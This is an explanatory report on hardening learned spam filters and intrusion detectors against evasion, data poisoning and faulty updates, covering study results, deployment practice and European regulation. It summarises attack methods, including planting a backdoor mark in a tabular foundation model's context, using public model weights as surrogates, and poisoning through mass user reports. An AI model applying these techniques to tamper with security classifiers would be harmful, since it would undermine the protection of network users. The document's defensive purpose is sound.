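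The gap appeared again on the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where random forest caught 83% of unseen attacks, XGBoost 71% and the convolutional network 29%. Correcting the labels doesn't solve the problem. Zaro did not establish why the detectors failed. They may have learned shortcuts, or the unseen attacks may have had too little in common with the attacks used in training. Detection rates could be lower in practice, because a 1% false positive rate is too high for most networks and a stricter threshold would catch fewer attacks.

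### Public models as a head start

Instead of training a model from scratch, developers can fine-tune a published one on their own data, but an attacker can download the same published model. If the developer changed only the final layers, the attacker has an exact copy of all the earlier ones. A disguise that changes the output of these shared layers will probably also fool the finished detector, so the public model is a good surrogate even for an attacker who has none of the developer's data.

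Attackers who had the published weights of Magika, Gmail's file-type detector, fooled it far more often than those who developed their attacks on a separately trained copy. For a detector adapted from a public model, the attackers' success rate should fall between these two, depending on how much the developer changes the model.

In 2020, Severi and colleagues thought security companies would mostly avoid this kind of exposure because they preferred to train their own models. That is less true of language-model filters. Hasan and colleagues built all of theirs on other companies' models. An attacker can't download GPT-4o's weights, but can pay for access and test emails on it before sending them, with only the operator's instructions unknown.

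### Detectors that learn from the examples in front of them

Some newer models, called tabular foundation models, don't need adjusting. They are neural networks that have already learned from many tables of data. To use one as an intrusion detector, the operator gives it a set of labelled connections, called the context, along with each new connection to classify. Anyone who can change the context can immediately change how the detector classifies connections, without waiting for it to be retrained.

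In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, with a context of 2,000 connections. They planted a backdoor by giving ten connections the same extreme feature values and labelling them harmless. They then gave attacks from CIC-IDS2017 those same values. TabPFN-2.5 classified 96% of these attacks as harmless and TabICL 99.7%, while both models remained accurate on ordinary traffic.

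The backdoor was powerful because it repeatedly linked a mark to a false label. Other ways of tampering with the context had much less effect. When 20% of the context had wrong labels but no mark, TabPFN-2.5's accuracy was still 98.9%, though TabICL's fell to 88.2%. Choosing which genuine, correctly labelled connections went into the context had no consistent effect, though the researchers tried only one selection method.

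The planted connections were deliberately extreme, so a simple check for unusual values might have found them. The mark never worked on XGBoost, the conventional detector in the comparison, but XGBoost had been trained on a clean copy of the data, without the planted connections. The study therefore doesn't show that older methods are safer.

Nassiri and colleagues also tried to evade the models by altering only the connection to be classified. They warn that they treated every feature as changeable and didn't check whether real traffic could produce the altered features, so their figures measure a weakness in the model and not what an intruder could send. The same doubt applies to the backdoor, since an attacker would need real traffic that carried the mark. For the evasion attack, they used a surrogate trained on the target's own probability scores and didn't use the public base model,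 so the study doesn't measure how much that model would help an attacker.

The dataset's shortcuts appeared here too. Before the tests, the researchers removed seven packet-length features from CIC-IDS2017 because each one alone could separate attacks from harmless traffic with more than 97% accuracy.

### The update that crashed eight million computers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, its intrusion-detection software. More than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the update as part of regular operations and traces the failure to the company's own errors.

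The update contained hand-written rules for recognising suspicious behaviour, which are separate from Falcon's machine-learning models. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a new type of rule that the company added in February 2024. Rules of this type could compare up to 21 pieces of information about a program's activity, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20.

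This made no difference for months because the tests and the first rules of this type accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to look it up. One of the new rules in July required a specific value there. The software then tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, which crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike used a program to check new rules before release, but that program was also written on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values. The rules matched their specification, but nobody had tested these particular rules in the software that would run them.

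CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the Falcon software, but that choice didn't cover rule updates like this one, which were meant to reach them quickly. The security company that Vermeer and colleagues studied tested its rules for much longer, which gives attackers more time but also gives the company more time to find a faulty rule.

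A learned detector can have the same sort of mismatch without crashing. Suppose an update makes the feature extractor measure connection length in milliseconds, but the model was trained on seconds. The model still receives the right number of inputs, so it keeps running, but every connection now appears a thousand times longer. The operator may not find out until an attack gets through.

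## Building resistance to unusual inputs before deployment

The rules, blocklist entries and extra checks that operators add to a deployed detector rely on known signs, such as a reported domain, so they don't protect the first victims of a new attack.

Operators also repeat each other's work. Microsoft's advice about invisible characters and Proofpoint's about score headers left each organisation to make its own changes. If 2,000 organisations each spend three hours on a change like this, the total is 6,000 hours, and any organisation that misses the announcement stays exposed. A developer who fixes the product does the work once. The duplication matters less for a service like Gmail, where one company runs the filter for everybody and can apply a new rule for every user at once.

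Developers can't foresee every attack, but they can limit the damage from unforeseen inputs, for example by not letting one stranger supply much of the training data, or by ignoring properties that an attacker can set freely. They also have to allow for unusual inputs that are harmless.

### Data with a known origin

Developers can record where each training example came from, when it arrived, who submitted it and who or what labelled it. For public training data, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, recommends that they record at least the source, such as a web address, and the time of collection.

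These records make bad data easier to remove later, though they don't keep it out. Vassilev and colleagues describe "poison forensics", which traces a model's mistake back to the training examples that caused it. A developer who knows where those examples came from can then delete everything from that source and retrain the model.

Vassilev and colleagues also mention an incident at VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Somebody submitted similar but not identical samples of one family of ransomware, malware that locks files until the victim pays, and this caused the family to be misclassified. Vassilev and colleagues don't say how many accounts took part. If only a few did, a record of where each sample came from could have exposed the attack, but it would have been much less useful if the samples had come from hundreds of unrelated accounts. For email, such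 records also reduce privacy, because they link messages to the people who received or reported them.

A developer can also limit how much any one contributor affects training. Bursztein suggests capping the number of examples from each user, or giving a user's examples less weight as they report more. Suppose a filter retrains on 10 million reports and an attacker wants to supply 1% of them, or 100,000. A single account could do this without a cap, but the attacker would need 10,000 accounts if each were limited to ten reports. With declining weights, an account's first report might count fully, its second as a half, its third as a third, and so on, so a thousand reports would count as about 7.5.

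Bursztein bases this advice on experience at Google and gives no measurements of how well it works. As with limits on probing, attackers can get around a cap by buying accounts. The cap also discards good data, because a company's security team may report thousands of genuine phishing emails. The developer can raise the cap for contributors it has verified, but this makes their accounts more valuable to steal.

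Limiting how many different words the filter learns from one message would have protected it better against Nelson and colleagues' dictionary emails than capping messages per sender. With a cap of ten messages per sender, eleven senders could have supplied all 101 emails.

Some training methods put a firm limit on an attacker's influence. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Vassilev and colleagues list, divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. If the developer puts all of an account's data into the same part, that account can affect only one vote. Suppose 40 of 50 models classify a message as spam and 10 classify it as legitimate. An attacker would have to change 15 votes to produce a tie, which requires accounts in at least 15 parts. But each model is trained on only 2% of the data, so it will probably make more mistakes. An attacker with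 10,000 accounts is also likely to have some in every part.

Developers can also search the data for poisoned examples before training. One method tests each example and leaves out those that make the model less accurate. Methods like this work best when the attacker controls a large share of the data. Severi and colleagues found that some cleaning methods failed against their attack, which added a hidden mark to harmless files. Cleaning also has a theoretical limit, because without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data.

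Developers can use the dates in the records to make a more realistic test, one that contains only mail that arrived after the last training message. Often they test a filter on a random fifth of the mail they have collected. But spam arrives in campaigns, so if a campaign has 1,000 nearly identical messages, about 800 will be in the training data and 200 in the test. The filter then does well by recognising copies of what it has already seen. When the test contains only later mail, some of the campaigns in it are new to the filter.

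Incer and colleagues tested their monotonic detector on later data and found how much it declined in little more than a year. A random split would have hidden that decline. The drawback of testing on later data is that the developer can't train on the newest data until the test is over. The developer can then retrain on everything, but the model that reaches customers is not quite the one that passed the test.

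### Features that outsiders cannot easily change

The next decision is what the detector should measure. In *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy give each feature of a network flow a score from 0 to 1, depending on how easily an outsider could change it with real traffic that still works as an attack. The score is the geometric mean of five parts:

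PS = (PS₁ × PS₂ × PS₃ × PS₄ × PS₅)^(1/5)

- PS₁ is 0 if the feature identifies a protocol, address or port, or describes something the connection needs in order to work. Otherwise it is 1.
- PS₂ depends on how many values the feature can take. It is 0 for one value and 0.5 for two, then rises steadily to 1 at 255 values.
- PS₃ is 0.5 + 0.5/2ᶜ, where c is the number of other features that are closely correlated with this one.
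- PS₄ is 0 if the attacker has no access to the feature, as with some measurements of the victim's replies. It is 0.5 if the attacker can influence the feature only through several others, and otherwise 1.
- PS₅ is 0.5 for averages and other features that depend on every packet in the flow, and otherwise 1.

A single zero makes the whole score zero. Features with a score of 0 are in the low class, and those with 0.87 or more are in the high class. These examples are invented:

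| Feature | PS₁ | PS₂ | PS₃ | PS₄ | PS₅ | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest gap between packets sent (three correlated features) | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | High |
| Yes/no flag that the sender sets | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | High |
| Average size of packets sent (three correlated features) | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 | Medium |
| Average size of replies, unrelated to anything sent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Low |
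| Destination port | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Low |

The cutoff of 0.87 is the fifth root of 0.5, so a feature stays in the high class if only one part is as low as 0.5. The values and cutoffs depend partly on judgement, and elShehaby and Matrawy expect engineers to adjust them. By their scoring, 18 of the 47 features in UNSW-NB15 and 31 of the 88 in the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are in the high class.

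They then trained four detectors using only the low-scoring features. This table shows each detector's F1 score:

| Detector | UNSW-NB15, all features | UNSW-NB15, low-scoring only | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, all features | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, low-scoring only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 95.6% | 95.4% | 99.97% | 99.98% |
| Support vector machine | 95.4% | 95.4% | 99.91% | 99.89% |
| Random forest | 96.1% | 95.9% | 99.99% | 99.98% |
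| Convolutional network | 95.7% | 95.4% | 99.97% | 99.96% |

Dropping nearly half of the features in one dataset and more than half in the other made almost no difference, but it stopped every attack the researchers tried. They also used code from Apruzzese and colleagues' earlier work to add random bytes to recorded packets from a third dataset. Before the change, this fooled the support vector machine in 39% of attempts with UDP and 23% with TCP, two common network protocols. It fooled the convolutional network in 38% of UDP attempts and no TCP attempts, and never fooled the other two detectors. After the change, it fooled none of the four detectors.

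When the detector replaced the high-scoring features with a neutral value, the success rates of two calculated attacks on the UNSW-NB15 dataset fell from 20% and 60% to zero. Adversarial training cut the rates to 0.8% and 3.9%, but generating the examples took more than 40 minutes per attack.

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because changing features that a detector ignores can't affect its output. They mainly confirm that these attacks change the features scored as easy to change. An intruder who uses another program or command, as in Verkerken and colleagues' experiment, may also change the replies and other features scored as out of reach.

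The small loss of accuracy may not carry over to working networks either. The protocol always gets a score of zero, so the detector keeps it, although it is one of the shortcuts that Flood and colleagues found in UNSW-NB15. elShehaby and Matrawy also turned the destination's address into a region and used that as a feature. They argue that this is safer than using the address itself, but in a staged dataset the region could still reveal where the attacks were aimed. A detector on real traffic might have fewer such clues and therefore lose more accuracy without the discarded features.

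The loss of information was obvious with the quickest version of the defence, which leaves the trained model unchanged and masks features only once it is in service. On the third dataset, the support vector machine then caught 31% of malicious flows instead of nearly all of them, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.44. About one in nine of the convolutional network's alarms became false. Adjusting the support vector machine's threshold and probabilities raised its F1 score for malicious traffic to 0.82. Choosing the features before training is much safer.

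None of these tests held out a whole family of attacks from training. Zaro's results suggest that resistance to altered features is a poor predictor of how well a detector catches unseen attacks, and a detector with fewer features could be worse at catching them.

### One reading of every message

Normalisation is most useful in the parser that all of a product's detectors share. The parser decodes each part of a message, removes invisible characters and converts different encodings of the same text to one form. The keyword rules, the word-counting classifier and the neural network then receive "funding" as one word, even if an attacker has put invisible characters inside it. If each detector cleans the text separately, a trick that one handles may still fool another.

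A parser can also remove too much. Persian uses an invisible character to separate parts of some words, and some flag emojis need tag characters. Replacing Cyrillic letters with similar Latin ones helps expose a fake English brand name but would ruin a Russian email. The disguise is also useful evidence, so the parser should pass on a count of what it removed along with the cleaned text. A mistake in the parser affects every detector and customer, because they all share it.

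Normalisation handles only the tricks its developers have listed. RETVec, a text encoder from Google, learns to tolerate changes to spelling in general. An encoder turns words into numbers for a neural network. Most encoders look up words or fragments in a fixed list, which may not include a misspelt word. In *RETVec*, Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain that their encoder doesn't need a list. It converts each character's Unicode number into 24 binary digits and uses up to 16 characters of a word, which gives 384 digits. A small neural network compresses these into 256 numbers.

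The researchers trained this network on words from 157 languages and on random strings of characters. They made several versions of each word by deleting, inserting, replacing or swapping up to a quarter of its characters, and trained the network to give versions of the same word similar numbers. "Fundng" should therefore get numbers close to those for "funding", even if that misspelling was not in the training data.

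To test this, they trained a small transformer with each encoder to sort news articles by topic. They then attacked 1,000 articles with the same three published attacks that Kulal and colleagues used on phishing emails:

| Encoder | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece | 89.8% | 25.8% | 71.3% |
| fastText | 92.6% | 40.5% | 56.3% |
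| RETVec without its trained network | 93.0% | 50.6% | 45.6% |
| RETVec | 93.7% | 51.7% | 44.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from reading characters directly rather than from training on altered words. Even with RETVec, almost half of the attacks worked. It was least resistant to deleted characters.

RETVec also works in Gmail. Google (2023) reported that switching to it improved the spam detection rate by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut the model's use of Google's AI chips by 83%. A filter that already catches most spam can't catch 38% more, but the research paper gives a clearer figure. In a test on Google's internal data, at a false positive rate of 0.80%, RETVec caught 38% of the spam the old filter had missed, which raised the detection rate by about 0.51 percentage points. If both figures describe the same change, the old filter missed about 1.3% of spam (0.51/0.38),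 and detection rose from roughly 98.7% to 99.2%.

That is still a large gain for a service of Gmail's size, and the best evidence here that a change made before deployment improved a working filter. But the figures are Google's own, describe only one model within Gmail's filter, and don't show how much of the extra spam had disguised spelling.

The savings depend on the hardware. With a graphics processor, RETVec converted a test collection in a third of the time that SentencePiece took. Without one, RETVec still finished before SentencePiece because it used more processor cores at once, but it needed over four times as much processor time in total. A developer who switches encoders also has to retrain the classifier. Tolerating misspellings doesn't help when a language model rewrites a phishing email in perfect English.

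### An acceptance test

Whether or not the developer uses a robust classifier or adversarial training, each new model should pass a test before it replaces the old one. Bursztein recommends a fixed set of attacks and normal content that every new model must classify correctly before launch. Models make some mistakes, so the developer has to decide in advance how many are acceptable.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 legitimate messages and 13,000 spam messages that neither the old model nor the new one was trained on. The developer sets each model's threshold so that it flags exactly 100 of the legitimate messages, a false positive rate of 0.1%. The new model fails if its detection rate on any kind of spam is more than two percentage points below the old model's.

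| Kind of spam | Messages | Caught by old model | Caught by new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 10,000 | 9,850 (98.5%) | 9,900 (99.0%) |
| Spam with disguised words | 2,000 | 1,700 (85.0%) | 1,820 (91.0%) |
| Campaigns newer than the training data | 1,000 | 780 (78.0%) | 690 (69.0%) |
| All spam | 13,000 | 12,330 (94.8%) | 12,410 (95.5%) |

The new model catches more spam overall but fails because it does much worse on new campaigns. If the false positive rate weren't fixed, the developer could make the model pass by lowering its threshold until it caught enough of those campaigns, but customers would then lose more legitimate mail.

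The test needs a lot of legitimate mail. With only 1,000 messages, an error rate of 0.1% would be a single message, and the threshold would depend on chance. Even with 100 errors in 100,000 messages, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.08% to 0.12%. The 1,000 messages from new campaigns may also be weaker evidence than they seem. If they come from only ten campaigns, the new model may have failed on just one of them.

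A fixed test set catches some kinds of poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks that damage the whole model usually raise its ordinary error rates, so a filter poisoned with dictionary emails would misclassify the legitimate mail in the test set. The test set would probably still miss a backdoor.

The set of attacks also goes out of date, and developers who keep adjusting their models to pass it will eventually learn its quirks. To counter this, they can add new attacks regularly and keep part of the set hidden from the people who train the models. Somebody should also try to break each new detector using full knowledge of how it works, because published attacks alone are not enough. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which researchers defeated 13 defences by designing attacks specifically for them.

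### Silent trials, staged release and rollback

A model that passes can then run on live mail beside the old one without affecting what happens to any message, which Bursztein calls a dark launch. To compare the models, the developer only needs to examine the messages where they disagree.

Suppose a trial covers a million messages. The new model would block 1,200 that the old one delivers, and reviewers find that 15% of a sample of these are legitimate. The new model would also deliver 800 that the old one blocks, and 60% of those are spam.

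| Messages on which the models disagree | Spam | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new model blocks | 1,020 | 180 |
| Only the old model blocks | 480 | 320 |

The new model would therefore catch 540 more spam messages and wrongly block 140 fewer legitimate ones. The trial requires reviewers who are allowed to read people's mail and enough computing power to run two models. It doesn't reveal spam that both models miss. It also can't show how spammers will adapt, because they get no feedback from a model whose decisions aren't applied to their mail.

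The developer should preferably let the new model make decisions for only a small share of customers at first. If CrowdStrike's faulty update had gone to 1% of the affected computers first, and the company had waited for the results, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of more than 8 million. The other customers wait longer for protection, so the developer could send an urgent rule to everybody within an hour but take a week to release a new model or a change to the parser. CrowdStrike's failure shows that even the urgent rule should run for a few minutes on a small group of computers first.

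If something still goes wrong, the operator needs to recover quickly. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state". For a detector, this means saving the model, parser, feature extractor and threshold together, because an old model may not work with a new extractor. Restoring an old version also brings back its weaknesses. If the problem is poisoned data, the developer needs a record of when that data arrived to know which version is safe.

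Bursztein advises operators to practise for such an incident and to have a way to delay or halt processing while they investigate. Operators could hold incoming mail for an hour, for example, but they can rarely do that with network traffic. They therefore have to decide in advance whether a failed intrusion detector should let traffic through or block it.

### Detectors from different suppliers

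Before buying a second detector, a customer can check whether it misses the same attacks as the first. Suppose the customer tests both products on 1,000 attacks, and one misses 100 while the other misses 120. If their errors were independent, about 12 attacks would get past both (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.12). If 60 do, the second product catches only 40% of what the first one misses, although it catches 88% of attacks overall. That improvement may not justify paying for a second licence and dealing with a second set of false alarms.

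The evidence suggests that different models' errors often overlap. According to Vassilev and colleagues, several studies found that different models learn similar boundaries between classes, which helps an attack on one model work on another. Adding a different type of model gives more protection than adding a second one of the same type. The gradient attack that Flood and colleagues examined worked far more often on other neural networks than on a decision tree.

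Using detectors with different algorithms isn't enough if they learn from the same data. In one of Verkerken and colleagues' tests, all five kinds of detector missed the same changed attack. Two suppliers may also have the same blind spots if they buy the same threat feeds, copy labels from the same antivirus programs or adapt the same public model. Neither Vassilev and colleagues nor Bursztein measured how often commercial products fail together, so a buyer has to run a test like the one above to find out.

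A detector that uses completely different evidence is more likely to work. Bursztein describes how criminals began using Google's cloud computers to mine bitcoin after its price soared in 2017. Google hadn't anticipated the scale of the mining, but its existing anomaly detector, which monitored how customers' machines used resources, caught it because it looked so different from normal use. This is only one case, reported by the company itself, and mining is unusually conspicuous. An intruder who slowly copied a few files would be much harder to notice.

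### What a signature proves

Customers also need to know that the model they install is the one its developer released. ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one weight changes the hash. The customer calculates the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with the published one.

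An attacker who controls the download site could replace both the model and its hash. A digital signature prevents this because the developer creates it with a secret key, and customers check it with a matching public key. The attacker would have to steal the secret key or break into the developer's systems before the developer signs the model.

A component list records what a product contains, which for a detector could include the parser, the base model, the training datasets and the version of each. If researchers find a weakness in a public model, customers can check whether their own detectors use it. The list can also show that two apparently different products share a component. ETSI requires developers and operators to keep an inventory of such parts and their dependencies, which takes time to update whenever anything changes.

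Neither measure shows how a model behaves. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data that plants a backdoor, and then signs the model, the signature is still valid. A faulty update can also have a valid signature. ETSI therefore requires anyone who plans to use a released model to repeat its evaluation.

Even that can miss a hidden backdoor. Researchers have developed tools to detect backdoors, but Vassilev and colleagues note that most look for fixed patterns in image classifiers. A more general method requires training thousands of models for comparison. An attacker may tamper with the training program instead of the data, for example by manipulating its random choices. Vassilev and colleagues regard protection against poisoned models from suppliers as an open problem.

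### Standards and law as of December 2026

The voluntary guidance from Vassilev and colleagues, published by NIST in March 2025, covers learned spam filters and intrusion detectors but doesn't set a required level of security. Besides adversarial training, it describes two defences that have held up reasonably well. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and takes the most common answer, which guarantees that sufficiently small changes can't alter the result. Formal verification proves that no change within certain limits can make a model misclassify an input, but it is too slow for many large models. Both work better against small numerical changes than against a paragraph of words common in legitimate email added to an advertisement.

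ETSI's standard is more specific about what developers have to do. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It applies to AI systems meant for deployment, not to those built only for research. It defines AI systems to include any engineered system that makes decisions for goals set by people, which covers learned detectors and perhaps hand-written rules. Like other European standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

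Developers and operators who follow the standard must design their systems to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures, and must test those systems before deployment. The standard also recommends running new security tests after major updates and using independent testers. But it sets no maximum error rate and doesn't list which attacks to try, so developers could say they comply whether they test ten simple disguises or thousands. ETSI has published separate guidance on checking compliance.

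The EU's AI Act is binding, but its Article 15 applies only to systems the law classes as high-risk. These must be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. If a system keeps learning after deployment, they must also limit the risk that its biased outputs distort what it learns next.

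An ordinary spam filter isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Intrusion detectors are a closer case, because the list includes AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. But according to a recital, which explains the law's intention but isn't itself a rule, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components, so a detector that only looks for break-ins at a power company is probably outside Article 15. One that also shuts down equipment to protect people might be covered.

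Article 15 does not yet apply even to high-risk systems, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements. According to the National Law Review, the date for AI in critical infrastructure and other listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. High-risk systems on the market by the relevant date come under the law only if their design changes significantly afterwards.
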